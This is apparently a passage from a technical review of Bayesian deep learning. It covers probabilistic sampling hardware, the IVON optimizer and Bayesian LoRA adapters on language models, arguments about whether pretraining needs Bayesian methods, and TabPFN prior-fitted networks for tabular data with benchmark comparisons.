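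Bayesian deep learning has lagged partly because much Bayesian software came from statistics, where datasets are often small enough to process all at once. Duffield and colleagues, at the company Normal Computing, write that most common Bayesian packages were not designed for small batches, so they built their library, `posteriors`, around them from the start. The library works with existing language models such as Llama 3. It did not yet support K-FAC, a widely used compact approximation to the covariance matrix, and it relied on another library, Pyro, to check whether a chain had converged.

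Papamarkou and colleagues list seven libraries built on standard deep learning frameworks. One of them, bayesianize, was released with Ritter and colleagues' 2021 paper and can convert an ordinary ResNet-18 into a Bayesian neural network with one line of code. But the user still has to set limits on how much the weights can vary, and Ritter and colleagues found that choosing these limits well was key to their results. Convenient software was not enough, as adoption was still slow three years after bayesianize appeared.

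### Chips that draw samples

GPUs became useful for neural networks by accident, but engineers could build chips specifically for Bayesian inference. Papamarkou and colleagues cite Vikash Mansinghka's 2009 work and suggest that dedicated hardware might lead researchers to reconsider which inference methods are practical.

Many recent designs use probabilistic bits, or p-bits, which switch randomly between −1 and +1. A p-bit's neighbors determine its input I, and it takes the value +1 with probability (1 + tanh I)/2. That probability is 50 percent when the input is 0 and 88 percent when it is 1. Updating all the p-bits repeatedly is a form of MCMC called Gibbs sampling. *A Unified Performance-Cost Landscape of Parallel p-bit Ising Machines* (2026) lists Bayesian inference and neural network training among the tasks researchers have tried with p-bits, alongside the more common search for good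 solutions to optimization problems.

*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that connects a million p-bits across 18 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The machine made a trillion updates per second. It stored the connection strengths next to the circuits that used them, and sent only single bits between chips. It was tested on spin glasses, physics models of many tiny magnets whose interactions pull them in conflicting directions. With the same number of updates per magnet, it reached low-energy arrangements about as well as a GPU. When run three times as fast, it reached two target energies 2.2 to 2.8 times sooner, but it improved less per update, probably because chips were using outdated information about their neighbors.

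This machine is large for the field, but its task was very different from sampling a neural network's weights. Each magnet had two possible states and six neighbors, for about 3 million connections in total. ResNet-18 has 11 million continuous weights, and their posterior depends on how well the whole network fits thousands of images.

Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, built an FPGA prototype whose units take values between 0 and 1. They report that it factored the small number 4,891 into 67 and 73 about 33,000 times faster than a standard binary method in software. Most of that gain came from describing the problem with two continuous variables instead of 133 binary ones, which made it about 3,000 times faster on an ordinary processor, and the FPGA added a further factor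 of 11. The prototype used digital random numbers, and they left physical sources of randomness to future work. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) likewise relies on projections for magnetic devices that would generate random numbers physically.

For neural networks, faster random number generation would help very little. With a batch of 512 examples, one training step takes roughly 3,000 arithmetic operations per weight in a simple layer, and the basic sampler adds one random number per weight. Even if producing that number took as much work as 30 operations, a chip that eliminated this work would reduce the step's total computation by only about 1 percent.

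Moving data can also cancel out the benefit of low-energy sampling. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) estimates from circuit simulations that a p-bit update on hardware called Z1 uses about a thousandth of the energy of a read or write. If a program needs one read for every 1,000 updates, reading accounts for about half the energy, so even updates that used no energy would only halve the total.

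A comparison of complete systems is less encouraging. *MC²A* (Zhao, Yin et al., 2025) presents an accelerator for several kinds of MCMC, with the sampling and arithmetic units close together to reduce communication. The paper reports that it was 308 times as fast as an ordinary processor, but only 1.4 times as fast as a GPU and twice as fast as a TPU. That is a small advantage for a specialized chip, given the cost of developing one and the speed at which GPUs improve.

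Amortized inference avoids most of these difficulties by turning inference into ordinary network training. A prior-fitted network, for example, learns from small batches of synthetic datasets, keeps one set of weights and needs no acceptance test. Scientist AI's Predictor would also be a single network that answers in one pass, so its developers could train and run it on the chips already used for language models.

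## Bayesian training and fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have mostly tested weight posteriors on image classifiers with at most tens of millions of weights. Language models are a harder test, because even small ones now tend to have billions. Since 2024, some researchers have trained whole language models with a variational method that takes only a little longer than ordinary training. Others have kept the original model fixed and put a posterior over a small number of weights added during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a finished model to a narrower task. Both approaches now run on models with several billion weights. But there is a good argument that pretraining, the first and largest stage, leaves Bayesian methods little to improve.

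### A variational method that works like Adam

Developers have trained most language models with an algorithm called Adam or its close variant AdamW. For each weight m, Adam keeps a running average g of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then takes the step

m ← m − α g / √v

so weights with large gradients don't take disproportionately large steps. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which does nearly the same arithmetic but learns a distribution over the weights.

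IVON gives each weight w its own Gaussian, with mean m and variance σ², and minimizes

λ E_q[ℓ(w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where ℓ is the average loss per training example and λ is normally the number of examples. This is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed. Let the prior be a Gaussian centered at zero with variance 1/(λδ), and let h be the curvature of the loss, averaged over q. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

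σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

As in the Laplace approximation, the curvature of the loss sets the width of the Gaussian. The derivative with respect to m is λ(g + δm), where g is now the average gradient over networks drawn from q. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which here is λ(h + δ), so the step for the mean is

m ← m − α (g + δm) / (h + δ)

This is Adam's step with h + δ in place of √v, plus a term that shrinks the weights slightly, as AdamW also does.

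Computing the curvature directly would take too long, so IVON estimates it by drawing a random w from the Gaussian, computing the gradient there and multiplying that gradient by (w − m)/σ². For example, the loss 2w² has a curvature of 4 everywhere. With m = 1 and σ = 0.1, a draw of 1.1 has a gradient of 4.4 and gives an estimate of 44, while a draw of 0.9 has a gradient of 3.6 and gives −36. Both estimates are far off, but their average is exactly 4. IVON therefore averages its estimates over many thousands of steps. A correction term prevents h + δ from falling by more than half in one step, so the variance stays positive.

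Like Adam, IVON needs one gradient per step and stores two extra numbers per weight. An earlier variational method, VOGN, had to square the gradient of every example separately and took nearly twice as long as AdamW on a small image classifier. IVON took the same time as AdamW on that classifier, and its main extra work on larger networks is sampling the random weights.

### Results on GPT-2 and ImageNet

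Shen and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, on 49.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely options.

| GPT-2 version | Perplexity with AdamW (lower is better) | Perplexity with IVON | Hours with AdamW | Hours with IVON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
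| 125 million weights | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| 355 million weights | 14.5 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| 773 million weights | 13.0 | 12.6 | – | – |

For the largest model, IVON raised the typical probability of the correct next token by about 3 percent over AdamW. Training the two smaller models took about 20 percent longer with IVON than with AdamW on the same amount of text, so AdamW might have closed part of the gap with the extra time. Still, earlier samplers needed ten or a hundred times as much compute.

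On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classifier trained with IVON reached 77.5 percent accuracy, against 75.2 percent with AdamW and 76.6 percent with plain gradient descent, the stronger baseline for this kind of network. The IVON figure comes from averaging 64 networks drawn from the posterior, but a single network with the mean weights scored 77.3 percent. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from a better point estimate, and a developer could get it by running just one network. Averaging mattered more for calibration, where it cut the error from 0.035 to 0.022, compared with 0.038 for plain gradient descent.

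On CIFAR-10, an ordinary deep ensemble of five networks was more accurate than IVON (93.6 percent against 92.7 percent), but IVON was better calibrated. Combining five separate IVON runs raised accuracy to 94.4 percent. An earlier version of this combination won a 2021 competition to match the predictions of a reference posterior that had taken hundreds of TPUs to compute. This is good evidence that IVON's posterior is more than random noise.

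### The largest models trained with IVON

The 773-million-weight GPT-2 still appears to be the largest language model pretrained with IVON. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) tested an improvement to IVON on the smaller, 125-million-weight version. The change lowered perplexity but required more gradient computations, and tripling the batch size worked about as well with the same amount of computation.

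Non-Bayesian optimizers have moved to larger models much faster. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon, which also dates from 2024, on models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Each run took about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly 200 times as many as the largest IVON pretraining run. Muon matched or beat AdamW, and its advantage grew with the batch size. Developers are therefore willing to replace Adam when they expect a clear gain in training efficiency, so habit alone doesn't explain IVON's slower spread.

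IVON has gone further in fine-tuning. The largest models trained with it by late 2026 seem to be the 7-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) first fine-tuned both models on about 2 million examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, 16 in this case, and learns from the contrast between right and wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. To make the solutions vary more, Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew four slightly different networks from the IVON posterior and used each to write four of them.

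The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.0 percent for Olmo 3, up from 43.0 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 46.9 percent for Qwen2.5-Math, up from 45.4 percent. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. Training took about 1.5 times as long, despite using almost the same amount of arithmetic. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the slowdown to software designed to run one model at a time.

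This experiment used the posterior to explore rather than to estimate uncertainty, and IVON had learned little about which weights were uncertain. After the first stage of fine-tuning, fewer than 8 percent of the curvature values had moved more than 10 percent from their shared starting value. The initial settings for Olmo 3 imply a standard deviation of about 0.001 for every weight. Training collapsed when the researchers chose a λ that raised it to about 0.003. What IVON had learned still mattered somewhat during reinforcement learning, since fixed noise of the same size did worse than ordinary training.

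### Putting a posterior over adapters

Most Bayesian work on language models has avoided the full set of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with little memory, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. These added weights form an adapter, which is small enough for methods that would be impractical on the whole model.

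Yang, Aitchison and colleagues published Laplace-LoRA in 2024. They train the adapter as usual, then apply a Laplace approximation to its weights, which takes another pass through the training data. They store the covariance as compact factors for each layer. To make predictions, they treat the model's outputs as a linear function of the adapter's weights, so a Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over outputs.

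This last step requires knowing how every output changes with every adapter weight. A multiple-choice question has only a few outputs, but free text has one for each token in the vocabulary. With 4 million adapter weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing these numbers at 4 bytes each would take about 2 terabytes.

Two later methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning. BLoB, also from 2024, learns a mean and variance for each weight in A but treats B as a point estimate. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, applied IVON to both matrices and then deleted the 10 percent of adapter weights with the highest variance. They compared all three methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, and averaged the results over six sets of commonsense questions:

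| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA with AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| Laplace-LoRA, diagonal covariance | 76.4% | 0.199 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, average of 10 samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
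| IVON, average of 10 samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model severely overconfident. It was right about 80 percent of the time but roughly 98 percent confident. The worst case was a small set of two-choice questions. The ordinary adapter got 70 percent of them right, but its negative log-likelihood was 3.27, far worse than the 0.69 from giving both answers 50 percent every time. Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 0.60 without changing the accuracy, which is a large improvement but still only a little better than 0.69.

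Sampled BLoB was the best calibrated but lost a percentage point of accuracy, while IVON gained more than a point but remained more overconfident. IVON also raised a similar-sized Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 66.9 to 68.3 percent with the mean weights, and to 68.7 percent with samples from the posterior. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, so a developer who only wants better calibration cannot tell from it how much a posterior would add to that method.

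*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) explains why approximate posteriors often lose accuracy. If a model's predictions on the training data depend only on the sum of two weights, and the data show that the sum is 1, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2, so the true posterior is a long, thin ridge. A Gaussian that treats the weights as independent can't match that shape. If it is wide enough to cover much of the ridge, most of its samples have the wrong sum and fit even the training data badly. This may be why Laplace-LoRA lost three points with a diagonal covariance. Miani and colleagues avoid the problem by varying the weights only in directions that leave the training predictions approximately unchanged, but they tested this only on networks with up to 28 million weights.

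Haizhou Shi and colleagues proposed an even simpler approach in late 2024, called Training-Free Bayesianization. It searches for the largest amount of random noise that can be added to a finished adapter's weights without reducing performance on a small set of examples by more than a user-chosen tolerance. The method is easy to apply to existing adapters, but the width of the resulting distribution depends on that tolerance.

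### Ten versions of a layer in Llama 3

Duffield and colleagues sampled a larger part of a larger model. They froze all of Llama 3's 8 billion weights except the 218 million in its last attention layer. They then ran ten stochastic-gradient chains in parallel on a collection of science textbooks and kept the last sample from each, which gave them ten versions of the layer.

To test whether the model could recognize unfamiliar material, they removed the last word from 100 scientific statements and measured its uncertainty about the missing word. They repeated this with the statements translated into Samoan, which the textbooks did not contain. The main score is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement causes more uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

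| Model | Uncertainty measure | Detection of Samoan (higher is better) | Loss on English statements (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| One long chain | Total | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| One long chain | Disagreement between samples | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | Total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten parallel chains | Disagreement between samples | 0.95 | 4.40 |

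Sommer and Rügamer cite the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 as evidence that sampling works at scale, but the two figures use different measures of uncertainty. With total uncertainty for both, the rise is from 0.80 to 0.90. The remaining 0.05 comes from switching to the disagreement measure, which a point estimate can't provide. The slightly worse English loss may be due to chance, because ordinary fine-tuning varied by about 0.14 between runs.

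The experiment doesn't establish that sampling caused the improvement, because Duffield and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary ensemble of ten fine-tuned layers. They note that with a lot of data the sampler's added noise becomes very small, which makes the two methods nearly the same. The failure of the single chain also suggests that the benefit came from independent runs. That chain's samples disagreed less about Samoan than about English, probably because they all stayed near one solution. Samoan is also an easy test, since simple software can identify a language.

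In another experiment, Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on one book after another, using an adapter with about 200,000 weights. With ordinary training, the model's predictions on earlier books soon got worse. When they used the Laplace posterior from each book as the prior for the next, the model's predictions on earlier books stayed good. This supports the view that Bayesian methods help with sequential learning, though the adapter was very small.

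### When every example is new

Aitchison, a co-author of both Laplace-LoRA and the 2024 position paper in favor of Bayesian deep learning, doubts that Bayesian methods have much to offer in pretraining. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) starts with the loss a network would have on fresh data from the process that produced its training set, which nobody can compute exactly from a fixed dataset. A Bayesian averages this loss over every process that could have produced the data, weighted by posterior probability. The posterior predictive distribution minimizes that average.

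Ordinary training on a fixed dataset minimizes the loss on the training examples, which a large network can reduce almost to zero by memorizing the answers. But if training uses each example only once, every example is new to the network, so its loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of its loss on fresh data. Gradient descent then reduces the same loss that Bayesian averaging is meant to minimize. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) already made a similar point about overfitting but did not connect it to Bayesian averaging.

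The coin that landed heads three times shows how close the match can be. Suppose the forecast starts at 1/2 and moves a third of the way toward the outcome after the first toss, a quarter of the way after the second and a fifth after the third. This is gradient descent on the squared error with a shrinking step size. The forecast moves to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5, exactly matching the Bayesian forecasts from a uniform prior. A second pass through the same three tosses, with still smaller steps, raises it to 7/8. Further passes push it toward 1, the maximum likelihood estimate.

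But the match depends on the step sizes. A forecast that always moves halfway toward the latest outcome reaches 15/16 after three heads, despite also using each toss only once. Aitchison assumes plentiful data and small enough steps, so his argument shows that single-pass training has the right target, but not that it gets there with limited data. Even a dataset of trillions of words may mention a particular person or a rare kind of accident only once or twice, and for those topics the choice of step sizes and starting point still acts like a prior.

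The argument also assumes that the fresh data come from the same process as the training data, so it does not guarantee anything about unfamiliar situations. It covers only the final probabilities and does not show how much of the uncertainty more data would remove.

Repeated data break the argument because the weights already depend on an example when it comes up again. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) describes models for predicting ad clicks that suddenly start to overfit at the beginning of the second pass. According to the paper, this happens because the network's internal representations of examples it has seen differ from those of new ones, and its later layers quickly adapt to the representations of seen examples. Duplicates cause the same problem within a single pass, since a second copy of a web page adds no new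 information.

Aitchison's argument does not cover fine-tuning, which often uses a few hundred or a few thousand examples and repeats each one several times. One would therefore expect overconfident adapters like those in the Llama comparison. Aitchison likewise suggested, in his talk at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, which Fortuin and colleagues summarize, that Bayesian methods are easier to apply after pretraining, for instance to adapters.

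IVON's success on GPT-2 isn't a clean counterexample. Shen and colleagues used a text collection of only about 9 billion tokens, so training passed over it roughly five times. IVON also matched or beat AdamW on the training loss, which suggests better optimization more than less overfitting. That fits Aitchison's own expectation that Bayesian-inspired optimizers could remain useful in pretraining because they learn faster from each example.

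### Whether pretraining already does the work

Aitchison wrote in 2024 that developers "rarely, if ever" used Bayesian methods or ensembles in pretraining, though researchers sometimes did in later stages. Since then, no frontier laboratory appears to have reported using IVON, Laplace-LoRA or a similar method in a released model. The lack of reports is weak evidence about what laboratories do internally, because they publish few details of their training. But the main papers on these methods come mostly from universities and public research institutes, and the methods' gains so far are small enough that a laboratory could reasonably work on something else.

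If Aitchison is right, Bayesian deep learning lagged in language models partly because its main benefit had become less needed. Better samplers or faster chips would then do little to increase its use in pretraining, and he expects the field to become less important in machine learning as datasets grow. He makes an exception for science and statistics, where the aim is often to work out how uncertain to be given limited data.

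The same argument is more encouraging for Scientist AI, because its Predictor needs good posterior predictive probabilities rather than a posterior over its own weights. If one pass of ordinary training on plentiful data brings a network close to those probabilities, the thirty years of difficulty with weight posteriors would matter much less.

However, pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, which may differ from what is true. To teach the Predictor to predict what is true, developers might fine-tune it on statements known to be true or false. These would be far scarcer than sentences on the web, so training would probably have to repeat them. Ordinary training that repeated a small dataset made Llama 98 percent confident but only 80 percent accurate, so Bayesian adapters could be more useful to Scientist AI than Bayesian pretraining.

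## TabPFN and prior-fitted networks: Bayesian prediction that beat strong baselines

Aitchison's argument that single-pass training aims at the Bayesian answer depends on a supply of new examples, which simulation can keep providing after real data eventually run out. A prior-fitted network learns from millions of simulated datasets and then makes predictions for real ones. The best-known example, TabPFN, works on tables, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient. By 2025 it was more accurate than the methods that had led the field for about 20 years, at least on small tables. Most Bayesian methods for neural networks had improved accuracy only a little.

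### Training on simulated datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method in December 2021. The training loop is short:

1. Draw a data-generating process from the prior. For the coin, this means drawing θ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Use that process to generate a dataset, such as four tosses.
3. Hide some of the outcomes, such as the fourth toss.
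4. Have a transformer predict the hidden outcomes from the rest, and adjust its weights to reduce the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome.
5. Start again with a new process and a new dataset.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a real dataset and a new case as input, much like a prompt for a language model. The network then outputs a probability distribution for the new case in one forward pass.

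Suppose the program simulates 1,000 coins with θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 250 of them land heads on all three visible tosses, and about 200 of those 250 also land heads on the hidden fourth toss. The network receives the same input in all 250 cases, so it has to give the same forecast q for heads each time. Its total loss on them is

−200 log q − 50 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 200/250 = 0.8. That is the Bayesian answer of 4/5, but nobody had to work out the posterior 4θ³, and the network never received the value of θ. Coins with a high θ produce three heads more often, so they make up more of the 250, by exactly the amount that Bayes' rule requires. If the visible tosses include two, one or no heads, the best forecasts are 60, 40 and 20 percent.

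### Why the log loss leads to the Bayesian answer

The general proof follows the same steps. Let D be the visible part of a simulated dataset, x the known features of a hidden case and y its outcome. Training minimizes the expected loss

L = E[−log q(y | x, D)]

Now take only the simulations that share a particular D and x. The simulator drew each process from the prior and each dataset from its process, so the outcomes y in this group follow p(y | x, D), which is by definition the posterior predictive distribution. The average loss within the group is therefore

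−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian, and the network can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. For three heads, the entropy is 0.50, and a network that forecast heads with 95 percent probability would have an average loss of 0.64. The extra 0.14 is the divergence.

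The proof requires only a program that can generate datasets. MCMC and variational inference usually need a formula for how probable the data are under each hypothesis, which rules out many complicated priors.

The simplest inference method for probabilistic programs also relies on simulations that match the real data, and it fails on large datasets because matches become rare. A prior-fitted network won't be trained on the same thousand-row table twice either, but it generalizes from similar tables, as an image classifier does from similar pictures. The proof doesn't show how well this works, because it assumes that the network can represent the right answer and that training finds it.

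Müller and colleagues checked this on Gaussian processes, for which the exact answer is known. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it, and they stayed close on datasets with up to 2,000 points. The researchers then made the smoothness and scale of the functions unknown too, which meant no exact answer was available. The network came closer to the correct predictions than the No-U-Turn sampler did, and was 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer also came very close to the exact Bayesian estimate when the prior contained only two to ten possible distributions. But in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), the approximation got worse as the prior became more complicated and the data had more dimensions.

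Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show in a position paper, *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, that the original design couldn't solve the coin problem when every toss was heads. A transformer combines its inputs by taking weighted averages, and the average of identical items is the same however many there are. The network therefore gave the same forecast after three heads as after 300, although the right forecasts are 0.80 and 0.997. A later version of TabPFN works around this by adding random noise to the input so that no two rows are identical. Müller and colleagues suggest including an extra item with value zero in each average, because the average of n ones and a zero is n/(n + 1), which depends on n.

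### A prior made of random causal models

Gradient-boosted trees were the established method for tables. They build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Popular versions include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Ordinary neural networks had struggled with tables, partly because a column of numbers can mean blood pressure in one table and rent in another, so little of what a network learns from one table carries over to the next.

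To train TabPFN, its developers needed a prior over tables in general. The version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) draws a random causal graph for each dataset. Each arrow stands for a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, with some noise added. To generate one row, the program feeds random numbers into the start of the graph and computes the value at every node. It picks some nodes as the table's columns and another as the target, and hides the rest. It also distorts some columns, sorts the values in others into bins and deletes some entries, because real tables have these problems.

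The researchers trained each model on around 100 million such datasets. When the target is a number, the model outputs a bar chart of probabilities instead of a single bell curve, so it can represent two separate peaks.

Some of the random functions in this prior are themselves neural networks with random weights. The 2021 paper had used a Bayesian neural network as the whole prior. A transformer trained on that prior approximates the predictions from averaging over the posterior of the network's weights, without computing the posterior. It can also average over different architectures, which is awkward with MCMC because the number of unknowns changes from one architecture to another.

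### From a thousand rows to a million

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, applied the method to small classification problems in July 2022. Their network took less than a second per table and was "competitive with" the best existing methods. The company Prior Labs, which now develops TabPFN, lists the later versions and their limits in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026):

| Version | Date | Rows | Columns | Weights |
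| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | July 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

(The original announcement of *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gave a limit of 50,000 rows.)

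TabPFN v2, the version in *Nature*, was the first to take a clear lead. The researchers tested it on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets. For classification, they used ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and rescaled it so that the best method on each dataset scored 1 and the worst scored 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, while CatBoost averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after tuning. AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many kinds of model, reached 0.914. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds, and the others had up to four hours. With half of the training rows, TabPFN matched the next best method trained on all of them.

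The method therefore took about three years to go from its first paper to leading on small tables. Müller and colleagues built on a 2018 method called neural processes and on work from 2001 about networks that learn how to learn, so one could also count from an earlier date. Counting from 2018, it took less than seven years. MacKay's Bayesian neural networks still have no comparable win after more than thirty years.

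### Tests by other researchers

The developers of a method choose their own tests, so results from other groups are stronger evidence. The main public leaderboard is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which launched in June 2025 with 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. TabPFN v2 could handle 33 of them, and on those it beat the alternatives, including tuned ensembles, "by a large margin". In the comparison on all 51, which excluded TabPFN v2, ensembles of tuned neural networks and boosted trees took the top places.

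TabArena isn't fully independent of TabPFN. Two of its authors helped create TabPFN v2, and one of them, Frank Hutter, was affiliated with Prior Labs. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, a blog post by an outside author, says there is no reason to suspect anything improper but that it would be better for an independent party to run the evaluation. But the benchmark's code and results are public, and its authors also include a creator of two competing models.

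*Thinking in Depth* (2026), a paper from a rival group, reported these TabArena results by October 2026. The last column converts each Elo score into an expected win rate against LightGBM. A lead of 400 points corresponds to a win rate of 91 percent.

| Method | Elo | Expected wins against LightGBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabFM (Google), default settings | 1883 | 91% |
| EXAONE-Tabular, default settings | 1850 | 89% |
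| TabPFN-3, default settings | 1729 | 80% |
| TabICLv2, default settings | 1651 | 72% |
| RealMLP (an ordinary neural network), tuned ensemble | 1558 | 61% |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1483 | – |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1468 | 48% |

The top four are all tabular foundation models, meaning pretrained networks that take a whole table as input. Their order is less settled. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) gives EXAONE-Tabular an average rank of only 13 on TabArena's classification tasks, behind even the smallest of the three Kumo-Tabular models, which NVIDIA (2026) released in September. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5, which is missing from the table above, beats TabFM by 84 points. In November, Kong (2026) announced in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's model, also trained on synthetic data, led all single models on TabArena. Large companies now compete to build these systems, which never happened with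 samplers for network weights.

Results in specific fields are more mixed. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found that TabFM predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately than several tree-based models and a fine-tuned language model. However, this was a single task, and some of the tree-based models were faster. Ioannidis (2026), in *TabBioMed*, compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that foundation models were the strongest family, but trees and tuned neural networks remained highly competitive and often won when computing time was limited. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. Results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) suggest that dataset size explains some of the disagreement.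 TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small diabetes and heart disease datasets but lost on two large collections of intensive care records, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other.

### Why this worked when weight posteriors did not

A prior-fitted network has only a point estimate of its own weights, but its output directly reflects uncertainty about the process that generated the user's table. It therefore doesn't need the covariance matrices, long sampling chains or stored copies of the weights that made other Bayesian methods use so much compute and memory.

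TabPFN v2 also needed to be trained only once, which took two weeks on eight consumer-grade GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. Spread over a million tables, that is about ten GPU-seconds per table. The far larger Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run by Izmailov and colleagues covered only one dataset, so anyone with a different dataset would have had to start again.

Most importantly, users could see the benefit in the scores they already cared about. TabArena scores two-class problems by ROC AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so TabPFN's win there didn't depend on calibration. Small tables also favor Bayesian averaging, because a few hundred rows leave many explanations plausible. A language model developer can often use extra computing power to train a larger network on more text, but a doctor with records of 300 patients usually can't get more patients. At the time of the *Nature*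 paper, 76 percent of the datasets on OpenML, a popular benchmarking site, had fewer than 10,000 rows.

It is harder to say how much of TabPFN's success comes from Bayesian averaging and how much from a good prior, because training on the log loss produces both together. Gaussian processes average over a posterior exactly, yet they never replaced boosted trees on tables in general, so averaging alone is evidently not enough. The prior over causal graphs was new, and Prior Labs has kept changing it between versions. Still, a prior like this would have been useless without a practical way to do inference with it, which prior-fitting provided.

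### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers datasets from the simulator, and a real table may be unlike any of them. Suppose someone trains a network only on coins with θ between 0 and 0.5, then gives it 300 heads in a row. An exact Bayesian with that prior would put the probability of another head just under 0.5, which is a bad forecast caused by the prior. The network might give a different answer, because it would almost never have seen such a run in training, so training would not have pushed its answer towards any particular value. Its forecast could be more sensible than the exact one, or worse. The 2025 position paper acknowledges both possibilities and adds that approximations can be poor even on data that the prior does cover.

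Grouped data provide a realistic test. If a table contains patients from ten hospitals and the user wants predictions for an eleventh, the new rows don't come from quite the same process as the old ones. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, many of them grouped. Foundation models won outright on half of the datasets, tied for best on another fifth, and lost on 42. After accounting for other differences, the researchers found that only grouped data and having more than 100,000 training rows significantly explained the losses. Several of the researchers worked for Prior Labs or had created the foundation models, so they had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. If anything, the test was slightly hard on TabPFN-2.6, which did much better on grouped data without the researchers' special processing of the group labels.

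Prior Labs responded by changing the simulator for TabPFN-3.5 to generate more tables in which the test rows came from a different group than the training rows. The model's results on grouped data improved, but we can't credit all of the improvement to the new prior, because the network was also about four times as large and the evaluation gave it the group labels. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did best on grouped data, on very large tables and on predicting later events from earlier ones, although TabPFN-3.5 closed most of the gap on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

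The uncertainty estimates are also tightly linked to the synthetic prior, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). A hospital that wanted trustworthy probabilities from TabPFN would need to check their calibration on its own patients, as with any other model.

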